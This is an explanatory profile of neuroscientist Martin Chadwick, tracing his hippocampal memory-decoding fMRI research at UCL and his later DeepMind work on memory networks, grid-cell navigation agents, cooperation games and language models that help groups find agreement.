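# Martin Chadwick: from memory research at UCL to language models at Google DeepMind

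## Chadwick's career, collaborators and the public record

Martin J. Chadwick is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how brains produce memory and thought. He trained at University College London (UCL), where he scanned people's brains while they remembered things. He later became a researcher at DeepMind, Google's London artificial intelligence company, now called Google DeepMind. There he has worked on artificial agents, programs that learn to act in simulated worlds, and has compared them with brains and with human players. He has also worked on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which he and his colleagues tested with human volunteers.

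No biography of Chadwick has turned up, and he has given few interviews. The dates of his career therefore come from the affiliations on his papers and a few listings.

### Doctoral work at UCL

Chadwick did his doctoral research with Eleanor Maguire. His page on Neurotree, *Martin J. Chadwick*, lists him as her graduate student at UCL from 2009 to 2012. Neurotree is an online record of who trained whom in neuroscience, and its users can add entries themselves, so the years may be wrong, but his papers fit them. Chadwick, Hassabis and colleagues (2010) gave the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging, a brain-scanning institute at UCL, as their address in *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus*. Chadwick, Bonnici and Maguire (2012) gave the same address in *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, a guide to the method for other researchers.

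Searches have found neither a catalogue entry nor a title for his thesis. He had his doctorate by 2014, when BBC News' *Similar memories benefit from 'extra space' in brain* quoted him as Dr Martin Chadwick, who had run the experiments in a new study from Maguire's group.

Maguire was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at UCL and deputy director of the centre where Chadwick worked. She became famous for brain scans showing that London taxi drivers, who typically spend about four years memorising the city's streets, had a larger rear part of the hippocampus than other people. Frith (2025), in *Eleanor Maguire*, recalls that she wanted every experiment to stay as close to real life as possible; for her doctorate, she had friends film routes through a Dublin suburb from a motorcycle. She died on 4 January 2025.

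The hippocampus is a structure deep in each side of the brain. People need it for finding their way and for episodic memory, which is memory of particular events they have lived through, including where and when they happened. The classic evidence, which Frith retells, comes from a patient known as HM. Surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides, along with some surrounding tissue, to stop his epileptic seizures. Afterwards he could not remember the events of his own day, though he could still reason and learn new skills.

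Researchers study healthy volunteers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, the smallest cubes of tissue it can record separately. In the 2010 study, each voxel was 1.5 millimetres on a side, which is small for a scanner but still holds many thousands of nerve cells. In Maguire's group, Chadwick specialised in decoding, which means training a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell what a person is remembering or seeing from the pattern of activity across voxels. The 2010 study was the first to decode individual episodic memories from activity in the hippocampus.

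That paper's second author is Demis Hassabis, who had just finished a UCL doctorate on the same part of the brain. His 2009 thesis, *Neural processes underpinning episodic memory*, showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus had trouble imagining new scenes, and that a healthy person's position in a virtual-reality environment could be decoded from the pattern across hippocampal voxels. He went on to co-found DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would hand over the daily running of the company. He is now Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

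### From UCL to DeepMind

After the doctorate, Chadwick seems to have changed departments within UCL. In *A Goal Direction Signal in the Human Entorhinal/Subicular Region*, Chadwick, Jolly and colleagues (2015) looked for a brain signal that represents the direction of a destination. The first address on the paper, which by custom is the first author's, is the Institute of Behavioural Neuroscience, part of UCL's psychology division. The same institute is listed beside Chadwick's name a year later, so Chadwick probably worked there in 2015. Hassabis was again an author, and the last author was Hugo Spiers, a UCL neuroscientist who had been a postdoctoral researcher with Maguire. No source gives Chadwick's job title in these years.

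Chadwick's link to DeepMind first appears in the record in a study of why people remember words they were never shown. The manuscript of *Semantic representations in the temporal pole predict false memories*, by Chadwick, Anjum and colleagues, lists Google DeepMind as his first address and the UCL institute as his second, and gives a Google email address for him. The paper was out by 16 September 2016, when the science blog MindBlog discussed it in *Predicting false memories with fMRI*. An interview published by Scientific American that year, *What Happens in the Brain When We Misremember*, also placed him at both institutions. The University of Oxford's notice for a talk he gave on 1 November 2016, *Dr Martin Chadwick*, has "UCL/Deepmind" under his name. The talk was about how the brain computes episodic memory and semantic memory (general knowledge of what words and things mean).

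These sources narrow down the date of his move but don't establish it exactly. He published from UCL in January 2015 and from DeepMind by September 2016, but an address on a paper often records where the researchers did the work, which can be a year or two out of date when the paper appears. UCL's ethics committee approved the false-memory study, for example, so its UCL address may reflect where the experiment took place as much as a post he still held. The Oxford notice is better evidence that he still had a tie to UCL in late 2016, since it describes the speaker and not a particular study. Even so, the joint label could mean that he had two paid posts, one paid post and an honorary one, or simply some involvement with both places.

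By 2022 Chadwick no longer listed a UCL address. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) gives DeepMind as his only affiliation. Two of his co-authors on that paper list a university as well as DeepMind, so he could have listed a second affiliation but evidently had none.

### Research at DeepMind

He continued to work on memory after the move. Neurotree's list for 2018 includes a study of the hippocampus with Raphael Koster as first author and one with Maguire on how people recall memories from long ago. It also includes the *Nature* paper on artificial agents that navigate using brain-like codes for space. A database of computer science authors, which lists him as *Martin J. Chadwick*, adds a 2020 paper on a neural network for combining memories, a 2021 paper on a model of human cooperation and four papers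 from 2022. It lists nothing for 2023 or 2024, although he and his colleagues published a paper in *Science* in 2024 on the Habermas Machine, a system for helping groups find common ground.

Neither list is authoritative. Neurotree uses software to match papers to people and asks visitors to flag mistakes, and the computing database omits nearly all of Chadwick's brain-scanning work.

Much of the work on agents depends on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect more reward. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain the method in general terms before applying it in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. An agent has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it observes. The policy is implemented by a neural network, a set of simple, connected calculations with adjustable numbers.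 The agent starts with no information about its world, and training adjusts the numbers to earn more reward over time. Later rewards count for less. In this team's setup, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1 percent, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

A language model is also a neural network, trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, piece by piece. Bakker and his co-authors wanted a model that could write statements that people who disagree would still accept. They started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, had it draft short statements on political questions, and asked people in the United Kingdom to rate the drafts from 1 to 7. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it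 further on a narrower set of examples, in this case the drafts whose average score for quality was 6 or more.

Two of Chadwick's colleagues on that project matter for his later career. Michiel Bakker, the paper's first author, was a researcher at DeepMind at the time; his current position is unconfirmed. Christopher Summerfield, the last author, is a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Oxford. He also held a position at DeepMind in 2022, but an April 2025 paper he wrote with Chadwick and colleagues at Yale and elsewhere lists only Oxford as his affiliation. That paper, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025), compared people who talked to a chatbot with people who wrote in a journal.

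Chadwick's listed affiliation was Google DeepMind in London in April 2025 and again in June 2025, on the paper by Hughes and his co-authors. That is the latest affiliation found for him. Searches found no paper of his from 2026 and no statement of where he works now. They also found no job title for him at DeepMind in any year, so it is unknown whether he has led a team there.

### Joint papers and personal views

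Almost everything public under Chadwick's name is a paper he co-wrote. In neuroscience, the first author usually did most of the hands-on work and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it, though teams sometimes depart from this custom. Some papers also include a contribution statement, a note on who did what, which is better evidence than the order of names.

The 2015 paper on goal direction includes a clear statement of who did what. All five authors helped to design the experiment. Chadwick and Amy Jolly collected the data, Chadwick analysed them, and he and Spiers wrote the paper. The statement doesn't show who first thought of the question, because "all authors were involved" could mean anything from having the idea to commenting on a draft.

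The false-memory manuscript gives less detail about who did what. Chadwick is the first author and a corresponding author, along with the Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter, and Spiers and Hassabis are joint senior authors. Chadwick very likely did most of the work, but these roles do not show how much of the design was his and how much came from Spiers at UCL and Hassabis at DeepMind, who each had a stake in the project.

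Credit for the 2010 memory paper is even harder to assign. Chadwick is named first and Hassabis second, but Hassabis had written in his thesis the year before that he could decode individual memories from hippocampal voxels, and he presented this as an extension of his own earlier work. The thesis and the paper very probably describe the same experiment, or at least overlapping ones. Both men may have done a large share of the work, and the order of names does not show how they divided it.

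Chadwick worked in larger teams at DeepMind. The 2022 paper on agreement has eleven authors, and a note marks Bakker, Chadwick and Hannah Sheahan as equal contributors. Their names are in alphabetical order, so Bakker's first place does not indicate who did more. Chadwick is third of seven authors on one 2025 paper and third of nine on the other, which shows little beyond the fact that he took part.

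The same caution applies to opinions. Heffner and his colleagues open their paper with the risks of chatbots, including false information in medicine and law and deliberate use to mislead people, and then turn to the possible benefits. The paper has seven authors, so it would be a mistake to quote that passage as Chadwick's view of AI, though he presumably had no strong objection to it.

Chadwick has given a few press interviews. In 2014 he suggested to the BBC that people with a larger CA3, one part of the hippocampus, confuse similar memories less because extra nerve cells or connections might keep the memories further apart. In 2018 he commented briefly to the press on the navigating agents. His closest remark to a general comment on AI came in a 2016 interview with *Scientific American*. He hoped that the research on false memory would lead to an understanding of how people use general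 knowledge to solve new problems, which he called "exactly the kind of problem current algorithms really struggle with." No statement in his own name has been found on the dangers of AI or on how governments or companies should control it.

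## Brain-scanning experiments on human memory

Between 2010 and 2016, Chadwick and his colleagues published fMRI experiments on how the brain keeps similar memories apart, represents directions, and confuses related words. The early experiments all relied on decoding.

### How decoding works

The older way of analysing fMRI data tests each voxel separately for greater activity in one condition than in another. It is good at finding regions involved in remembering, but it usually can't distinguish one memory from another. As Chadwick and colleagues explain in their 2012 guide, recalling either of two events raises activity across the hippocampus by about the same amount. Any difference may lie in the pattern, with one memory producing slightly more activity in some voxels and slightly less in others.

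In the guide's example, a volunteer recalls two memories, A and B, five times each. The researchers turn each of the ten recall trials into a list of numbers, one for each voxel in the hippocampus. They set one trial aside, train a classifier on the other nine, and then have it label the tenth as A or B. They repeat this for every trial and count the correct labels. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier does reliably better, activity in the hippocampus must carry some information about which memory the person was recalling.

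Testing on unseen trials is essential. With hundreds of voxels and only nine trials, a classifier can almost always find something that separates the As from the Bs, even if it is only noise that won't help classify a new trial.

In his decoding studies of the hippocampus, Chadwick used a linear support vector machine, a common type of classifier. It multiplies the activity of each voxel by a weight and adds up the results:

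score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ is the activity of the first voxel, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts memory A if the score is positive and memory B if it is negative. Training sets the weights to leave the widest gap between the two groups of trials. For three or more memories, researchers combine several two-way classifiers.

Many voxels contribute only noise, so researchers often choose the useful ones first. In the 2010 study, the team did this with a "searchlight", running a small decoding analysis on each voxel and its immediate neighbours and keeping the voxels where it worked best. The guide warns against "double-dipping", which means testing voxels on the same trials used to choose them, because they will naturally do well on those trials again.

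### Three film clips

For the 2010 study, Chadwick and colleagues recruited ten volunteers aged 18 to 24 and showed them three 7-second film clips. Each showed a different woman doing something ordinary, such as drinking from a disposable coffee cup and then putting it in a bin. The volunteers watched each clip 15 times and practised recalling it vividly.

In the scanner, participants closed their eyes and recalled the clips again. On 21 trials, seven per clip, a cue indicated which clip to recall. On another 30, they chose a clip themselves and pressed a key afterwards to report their choice. They also rated each recall, and the researchers discarded any trial rated below 3 out of 5 for vividness or accuracy.

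Guessing among three clips would be right 33% of the time. The classifier beat this in the hippocampus and in two neighbouring regions that supply much of the hippocampus's input, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus. It was more accurate in the hippocampus than in the entorhinal cortex (p = 0.035) or the parahippocampal gyrus (p = 0.048). A p value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if there were no real one, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p value is below 0.05.

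Decoding also worked when the team analysed the cued and free trials separately. The cued trials are the cleaner test because people's free choices aren't random, which complicates the statistics. Questionnaire answers showed no significant differences between the clips in how emotional they were or how much they resembled real memories, so those factors probably don't explain the result.

The comparison between regions is less secure, because both p values are only just below 0.05 and come from ten people. Such comparisons also call for caution in general, according to the 2012 guide, because the scanner's signal is noisier in some parts of the brain than in others. A classifier can therefore do worse in one region even if that region holds just as much information.

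Chadwick and colleagues also mapped where in the hippocampus the information lay. They marked each person's most informative voxels, overlaid the ten maps, and found that they overlapped most in three places: the front of the hippocampus on both sides and the back of it on the right. These places passed a threshold of p < 0.001, but the team did not correct for the number of voxels tested. About one voxel in every thousand will pass that threshold by chance, and because neighbouring voxels tend to have similar signals, false positives may appear in clusters. The map is a reasonable lead for later studies, but it does not establish where memories are.

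The team also concluded that memory traces stay stable even when people recall them many times. This is a fair inference for one scanning session, because the classifier could not have worked unless each memory produced a similar pattern on most trials. But the volunteers had thoroughly rehearsed the clips by then, and the experiment could not test whether a memory's pattern stays the same months later.

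### Two events and two backgrounds

The 2010 clips differed in their people, actions and places, so the classifier might have detected just one of these, such as a particular street, rather than a memory of the whole event. Chadwick, Hassabis and Maguire (2011) set out to remove this ambiguity in *Decoding overlapping memories in the medial temporal lobes using high-resolution fMRI*.

The researchers filmed one actress in front of a green screen. In one event she took off her jacket and put it over her arm, and in the other she took out an umbrella and opened it. They then placed both events against the same two backgrounds, which made four clips. Each event and each background appeared in two clips, so only the combination of event and background identified a clip.

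This design also tested a theory called pattern separation. Much of daily life involves the same few people and places, yet people mostly remember similar events separately. According to the theory, the hippocampus makes this possible by storing similar events as clearly different patterns of activity.

Fifteen volunteers watched each clip 12 times and then recalled each one 20 times in the scanner. The classifier distinguished the four memories better than chance in the hippocampus (P = 0.04). Its accuracy was not significantly above chance in the entorhinal cortex (P = 0.85), the parahippocampal cortex (P = 0.38) or the perirhinal cortex (P = 0.07), another neighbouring region.

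Chadwick and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus held distinct memories while its neighbours did not, but their results don't support so sharp a contrast. The perirhinal cortex came close to the significance threshold, and a significant result in one region alongside a non-significant result in another does not show that the regions differ. Showing that would take a direct comparison, which the main text doesn't include. The P values are also one-tailed, meaning that they count only results above chance. This is sensible for decoding, but a two-tailed test would have put the hippocampal P value at about 0.08.

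A related experiment also suggests that there is no sharp contrast between the hippocampus and nearby regions. Heidi Bonnici, Chadwick and others tested sixteen people on two very similar scenes. According to the 2012 guide, the classifier could tell the scenes apart in the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus, but it did best in the hippocampus.

The 2011 team then looked for a pattern shared by memories with the same background. They trained a classifier on the two memories of one event, which differed only in their backgrounds, and tested it on the two memories of the other event. It succeeded only in the hippocampus (P = 0.02). They also did the reverse, looking for a pattern shared by memories of the same event, and found nothing significant in any region. The events had distinctive objects too, and the classifier could not tell those apart, so it is less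 likely that it was picking up objects in the background, such as doors or railings.

But this success raised a problem for the main result. A classifier that could detect only the background could narrow four memories down to two and beat chance by guessing between them. Its mistakes should then mostly have been mix-ups between memories with the same background. Chadwick and colleagues checked and found that such mix-ups were, if anything, less common than mistakes in which both the event and the background were wrong. This is slightly odd, since memories with a pattern in common ought to be easier to confuse, and the researchers don't explain it.

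The researchers acknowledged that memories of the clips were not true episodic memories, because the volunteers had seen each clip 12 times, whereas a person lives through a real event once. They believed that recalling the clips vividly involves much the same processes as recalling a real event, but the experiment did not test this.

### Later evidence on individual memories

The volunteers had to recall the same few clips over and over because a classifier needs many examples of each memory. In the 2012 guide, Chadwick and colleagues call this repetition a notable limitation of the method. They also point out that decoding, like all fMRI, gives only correlational evidence. It can show that a pattern of activity goes along with a memory, but not that the brain uses the pattern to remember.

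Some studies in other areas reach accuracy scores of 80% or more, but the guide argues that a low score is to be expected when memories are complex or very similar. It argues that a result should be judged by whether it is statistically significant and whether other researchers can repeat it.

Maguire's group soon tried the method on real memories. *Memory consolidation in humans* (Maguire, 2014) describes an experiment in which volunteers recalled six events from their own lives, three from two weeks earlier and three from ten years earlier. The researchers chose events that had happened only once, and matched the recent and old memories for vividness and detail. They could decode both sets better than chance in every region they examined, and did about equally well with both in the hippocampus. Although the volunteers had to recall each memory several times in the scanner, the use of one-off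 events largely answers the worry that decoding works only for rehearsed film clips.

More direct evidence comes from recordings of single nerve cells. In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023), Kolibius, Roux and colleagues studied 30 people with electrodes implanted in the hippocampus. In the first of two experiments, each person saw an animal with two pictures of faces or places and made up a vivid story linking them. After a short distraction, they saw the animal again and tried to recall the other pictures. They learned and recalled each story only once.

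The researchers looked for neurons that fired unusually strongly both when a person made up a particular story and when the person later recalled it. They found 136 among 585 hippocampal neurons, significantly more than expected by chance, and most of these responded to just one story. A second experiment, with 216 neurons, gave a similar result. In that experiment the team also showed the pictures repeatedly outside the memory task, which let them exclude neurons that simply responded to a particular picture.

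These results fit the 2010 finding and extend it to episodes that people experienced only once. Kolibius and colleagues found no significant number of such neurons in the neighbouring parahippocampal region, but they had recorded only 104 neurons there, from five people, so they advise caution about the comparison. They also did not clearly link the neurons to successful memory. They found few for stories that people later forgot, but people forgot fewer stories than they remembered, and the difference was no longer significant after the team allowed for this. It is also unknown whether neurons like these produced the patterns in Chadwick's scans, because each voxel combines the activity of thousands of cells.

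Xue, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal patterns and associative memory*, studied the timing of brain activity by recording from the hippocampus of seven epilepsy patients as they learned pairs of items. Patients were more likely to remember a pair later if the rise and fall of activity while they learned it was more distinct from that of other pairs. This supports the idea behind the 2011 study, that distinct patterns help people remember. Xue and colleagues also cite that study for its weakest claim, that overlapping memories are easier to separate in the hippocampus than in the regions around it.

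### CA3, goal direction and false memories

In *CA3 size predicts the precision of memory recall*, Chadwick, Bonnici and Maguire (2014) investigated whether CA3, a part of the hippocampus with densely interconnected cells, could explain why some people may keep similar memories apart better than others. According to BBC News, 15 people recalled each of four films 20 times. The films combined two actions with two places. The researchers could tell the memories apart in CA3 but not in three other parts of the hippocampus. The patterns still overlapped in CA3, and people with more overlap reported more confusion between the films. People whose CA3 was larger relative to the rest of the hippocampus had less overlap and less confusion. The design and numbers match those of the 2011 experiment, so the two papers may well share the same scans. If so, the CA3 result examines the earlier finding more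 closely but does not independently confirm it.

Fifteen people is also a very small sample for linking the size of a brain region to ability. Clark, Dalton and Maguire (2023), in *Posterior hippocampal CA2/3 volume is associated with autobiographical memory recall ability*, measured the hippocampus in 201 healthy adults and counted the details they gave when describing events from their own lives. Across the whole group, the size of CA3 (measured together with its small neighbour CA2) was not significantly related to the number of details. The two were linked in the lower-scoring half of the group, but CA3 was no smaller on average in that half. The study measured how much detail people recalled, not whether they confused similar memories, so it doesn't contradict the 2014 result, but it suggests that people with a large CA3 don't necessarily have a good memory.

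In the 2015 study of goal direction, Chadwick and colleagues turned from memories of events to navigation. Sixteen volunteers explored a simple virtual world with four objects and a different landscape on each side (desert, sea, mountain or forest). In the scanner, they saw a view from one object and judged which landscape another object lay towards. The team measured how closely the voxel patterns on pairs of trials resembled each other, instead of training a classifier as before. In and around the left entorhinal cortex, the pattern for facing a direction resembled the pattern for having a goal in that direction. The researchers suggest that people work out where a goal lies by mentally turning to face it, using the same cells that track which way they are facing. When volunteers saw the same views but only had to name the landscape, this region showed no significant information about the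 scenes, so the result was probably not just a response to the pictures. People with a stronger signal for the direction they were facing did better on the task (r = 0.59), but the signal for goal direction had no significant link with performance.

The voxels in that study were 3 millimetres wide, too coarse to separate the entorhinal cortex from the adjoining subiculum. *Evidence for allocentric boundary and goal direction information* (Shine, Valdés-Herrera and colleagues, 2019) later reported direction signals in both regions. *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) linked goal direction to rapid sequences of activity in the hippocampus.

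In the 2016 study of false memory, Chadwick and colleagues used a well-known illusion in which people who have memorised "snow", "winter", "ice" and "warm" often wrongly remember seeing "cold". Eighteen volunteers in the scanner read 40 such lists of four words, along with the 40 words that the lists tend to evoke. For each list, the team measured how closely the brain's response to the four words resembled its response to the missing word, then compared this with published rates of false memory for the same list in other people. The two were correlated in only one region, the left temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe, where many researchers think the brain combines different kinds of knowledge about what things mean. The volunteers had also taken a memory test on the same lists at least three weeks before the scan, and each person's brain patterns matched their own errors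 better than other people's. Chadwick told Scientific American that people mostly share one code for meaning in this region, with slight individual variations that lead to different mistakes. The team scanned people while they read words, not while they misremembered them, so the study links false memories to overlap in meaning but doesn't show how the error arises. Greater overlap was also associated with better memory for the words that were on the lists, so the same code seems to help people remember accurately as well as mislead them.

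## Artificial agents compared with brains and people

Storing similar events as distinct patterns helps people avoid confusing them, but people also need to connect events they experienced separately. *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. You see a little girl with a woman at a summer camp, and a few weeks later you see the same girl with a man in a coffee shop. You might infer that the man and the woman are connected, although you have never seen them together.

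At DeepMind, Chadwick helped to study how the brain links facts learned separately, and to build a neural network that could do the same. In the laboratory test, a person learns that A goes with B and later that B goes with C, and must then work out that A goes with C. Chadwick also contributed to studies of navigation and cooperation. Each study had several authors.

### Linking separate memories

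In *Big-Loop Recurrence within the Hippocampal System Supports Integration of Information across Episodes* (2018), Koster, Chadwick and colleagues tested a theory of how the brain makes such inferences. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores the two memories separately and links them only when a person needs the answer. Seeing A brings back the memory of A with B. The hippocampus then outputs B, which returns to it as a new input, much as if the person had just seen B. This brings back the memory of B with C, which supplies the answer.

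The loop would run through the entorhinal cortex, whose deep layers receive output from the hippocampus and whose superficial layers send input back. Ordinary fMRI is too coarse to separate the layers, so the team used a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than the 3-tesla scanners common in brain research. They found that information people had retrieved from memory also appeared in the superficial layers, as the theory predicts. Activity in the deep and superficial layers was linked, and people with a stronger link did better at inference.

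Koster and colleagues concluded that the link between the layers is important for behaviour. But a correlation across people can't establish this, because something else, such as how well they had learned the pairs, might have affected both the link and their performance. The finding also doesn't rule out that people sometimes make the connection earlier, by thinking of A while learning that B goes with C.

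### MEMO

MEMO, a neural network designed for the same kind of inference, had ten authors, including Chadwick and four of his seven co-authors on the 2018 study. Its memory contained pairs of photographs. For sequences of three photographs (A, B and C), it held 32 pairs, two from each of 16 sequences. Each question consisted of a cue (A), the correct match (C) and a lure, which was the C of another sequence in the same memory. Both options were equally familiar, so the network could find the right one only by linking A to C through B. Random guessing would be right half the time.

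MEMO answers a question by searching its memory several times. In simplified form, each search has two steps:

w = softmax(Kq)

new q = wV

Here q is the current query, which begins as the question. K and V are two coded versions of everything in memory, K for searching and V for reading out. Multiplying K by q gives each stored pair a score for how well it fits the query, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The new query is a mixture of the stored pairs in proportion to their weights. A query about A can therefore retrieve the pair A and B, and the result can then retrieve B and C, as in the loop from the brain theory.

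MEMO also keeps the two items of each pair separate in memory, whereas an earlier design added them together. A second, smaller network determines when to stop searching. The team trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and penalizing extra searches.

They compared MEMO with three existing systems. The End-to-End Memory Network was the earlier design that MEMO built on. The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) was a DeepMind network that learns to read from and write to a memory. The Universal Transformer is related to the networks behind today's chatbots. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the hardest question for each sequence length.

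| Inference | End-to-End Memory Network | DNC | Universal Transformer | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 61.0 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 98.3 |
| A to D | 48.6 | 58.6 | 44.2 | 97.2 |
| A to E | 48.3 | 48.8 | 47.9 | 84.5 |

On the shortest sequences, MEMO had almost no advantage over the DNC, though it needed only 3 searches while the DNC needed 10 extra processing steps. On the longer sequences, the other systems performed close to chance. If anything, the comparison favored those systems, because the team reported the best version of each but averaged MEMO's best five.

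MEMO also did well at finding the shortest route through a network of points. When each point had three outgoing connections, the DNC correctly predicted the first stop on the route slightly more often (97% against 94%), but with five connections, MEMO was right 69% of the time and the DNC 30%.

Keeping items separate and searching repeatedly both improved MEMO's score. In a separate test on the A-to-C question, the model scored about 98% with both features, 73% without repeated search, and 53% when the team kept repeated search but merged the items.

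Banino and colleagues also traced which memories MEMO used. In one example, it retrieved the pair A and B on the first search and gave most of the weight to B and C on the second, a sequence they compared to the 2018 brain data. But another, equally accurate version of MEMO took seven searches and retrieved the memories in a different pattern, so the resemblance to the brain depended partly on how many searches a version used. And since the team had borrowed the loop from a theory of the hippocampus, MEMO's success shows that such a loop can solve the problem, but not that people solve it that way.

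### Grid cells in artificial agents

The work on navigation seemed to offer stronger evidence about the brain, because the researchers had not built in the feature that interested them. Grid cells are nerve cells in the entorhinal cortex, the region where Chadwick's UCL study had looked for goal direction. Each fires at many places as an animal moves around, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. The cells' combined activity indicates where the animal is. Many neuroscientists think grid cells also help animals work out the direct line to a goal, which is called vector-based navigation.

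Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with a neural network in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. Chadwick was the eighth of many authors. According to DeepMind's announcement (2018), the team first trained the network to track its position in a virtual environment, mainly from signals about its own movement. Animals do the same in the dark, and researchers call it path integration. Some of the network's units came to respond in grid-like patterns, although nobody had programmed them to.

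The team then connected this network to an agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells*, the agent did far better than agents without grid units. When a previously closed door was open and offered a shorter route to the goal, the agent tended to take it. Banino saw this as evidence of vector-based navigation, because the agent had to know where the goal was to recognise the shortcut.

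The study was appealing because it suggested why grid cells might have evolved. If a network trained only to track its position develops grid units, animals may have grid cells because they are a good way to track position. But this argument works only if the task produces the grid units, and critics suspected that the researchers' other choices produced them.

Schaeffer and colleagues made this case in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022). They tested hundreds of networks trained to track position, and most developed no grid cells, as *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) recounts. Grids appeared only with particular settings and when the training targets were artificial place cells, units that each respond to one location, with a peak of activity surrounded by a dip. A researcher who chooses that shape may be building in the grid pattern unintentionally.

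Attempts to repeat the 2018 result also suggest that it was fragile. *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* reports grid patterns in networks trained on batches of 10 examples, the size Banino's team used, but far fewer with larger batches. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, obtained grid cells, again with suitable training settings. They also found grid-like behaviour in networks doing non-spatial tasks. They took this as a sign that grids are a widely useful code, but it also weakens the link between grids and navigation.

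It is also unclear whether the 2018 units were really grids. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, describes them as only somewhat grid-like and cites a concern that they resemble grid cells no more closely than smoothed random noise does. Smoothing noise leaves blobs of similar size and roughly similar spacing, which can look like a grid.

Yet the review defends the broader idea, citing later networks that developed clearer hexagonal grids when trained on path integration. Networks can also form hexagonal grids without path integration if they must encode position efficiently, but those grids point in different directions. Path integration aligns them, as in real groups of grid cells. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) reports hexagonal grids both in a standard network trained to track position and in one that learned by a rule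 closer to how connections between nerve cells change.

This answers the claim that grids never arise reliably, but that is only part of the objection from Schaeffer's team. One of the main models in the review's defence was trained on place cells with the same peak-and-dip shape that the team had criticised. The 2018 agent is therefore still a good demonstration that a learned map of space can help an artificial agent navigate, but it is a weak explanation of why animals have grid cells, and the better evidence on that now comes from other models.

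### Clean Up

The last of these projects compared agents with people directly. In Clean Up, a simple video game, five players share an orchard and a river. They earn points by collecting apples, but pollution builds up in the river and slows, then eventually stops, the growth of new apples. Somebody has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and they can't collect apples while they do it.

Each player is therefore tempted to leave the cleaning to others. Hughes and colleagues classified their human players by how much they cleaned. A player who did little cleaning while the other four did their share collected about 466 apples in a round. Each player collected about 372 if all five did their share, and about 110 if none did.

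The team recruited 120 people, mostly in their early twenties, through UCL's psychology department and divided them into 24 groups. Each group played seven two-minute rounds in which players could identify one another and seven in which they were anonymous. Half the groups played the anonymous rounds first. In the identifiable rounds, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous rounds, all the other players looked the same, and each player saw only their own bar.

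The artificial agents learned the game by reinforcement learning, with an addition to the usual reward:

r = apples − α × (shortfall in cleaning) − β × (excess in cleaning)

"Apples" stands for the reward from the game itself, which came mostly from apples. The shortfall is how far an agent's recent cleaning fell below the group average, and the excess is how far it rose above it. The team set α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling below the average reduced the reward about 15 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount. They interpret this as a concern for reputation and a slight dislike of being exploited. Both terms can only reduce the reward, so agents could not earn anything from cleaning in itself. For the anonymous condition, the team added heavy noise to the agents' information about who had cleaned.

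The table shows the averages for a group in one round.

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

All the differences between identifiable and anonymous rounds were statistically significant, but anonymous groups of people still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points. The claim by Hughes and colleagues that "anonymity destroys human cooperation in this setting" is therefore too strong. The agents' earnings fell much further, by 44%. The two versions of the game had different settings for apple growth, pollution and round length, so it makes sense to compare the direction of the effects in people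 and agents but not their size.

It is not very surprising that both fell, since the agents' extra reward depended on information about cleaning that the researchers scrambled in the anonymous condition. How the groups shared the work is a more interesting test, because the reward didn't favour any particular method. Players could have divided the river into territories, but both people and agents relied more on taking turns when they were identifiable. Groups that took turns more also scored higher. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover because the apples soon thin out when a cleaner returns to the orchard, which cues somebody else to clean. Still, the difference in people's turn-taking was small, and in the team's statistical analysis it accounted for less than a third of the extra points that identifiable groups earned.

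People's concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 on a 7-point scale for the identifiable rounds and 1.8 for the anonymous ones, which is some direct evidence that they cared about their reputations. But the design does not rule out other explanations. The bars may have helped people coordinate by showing who had not cleaned lately. Players could also fine one another, and distinct colours would have made it easier to single out a persistent free rider. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation is necessarily what makes people cooperate here. They say other models might fit the same facts, though they knew of none that did.

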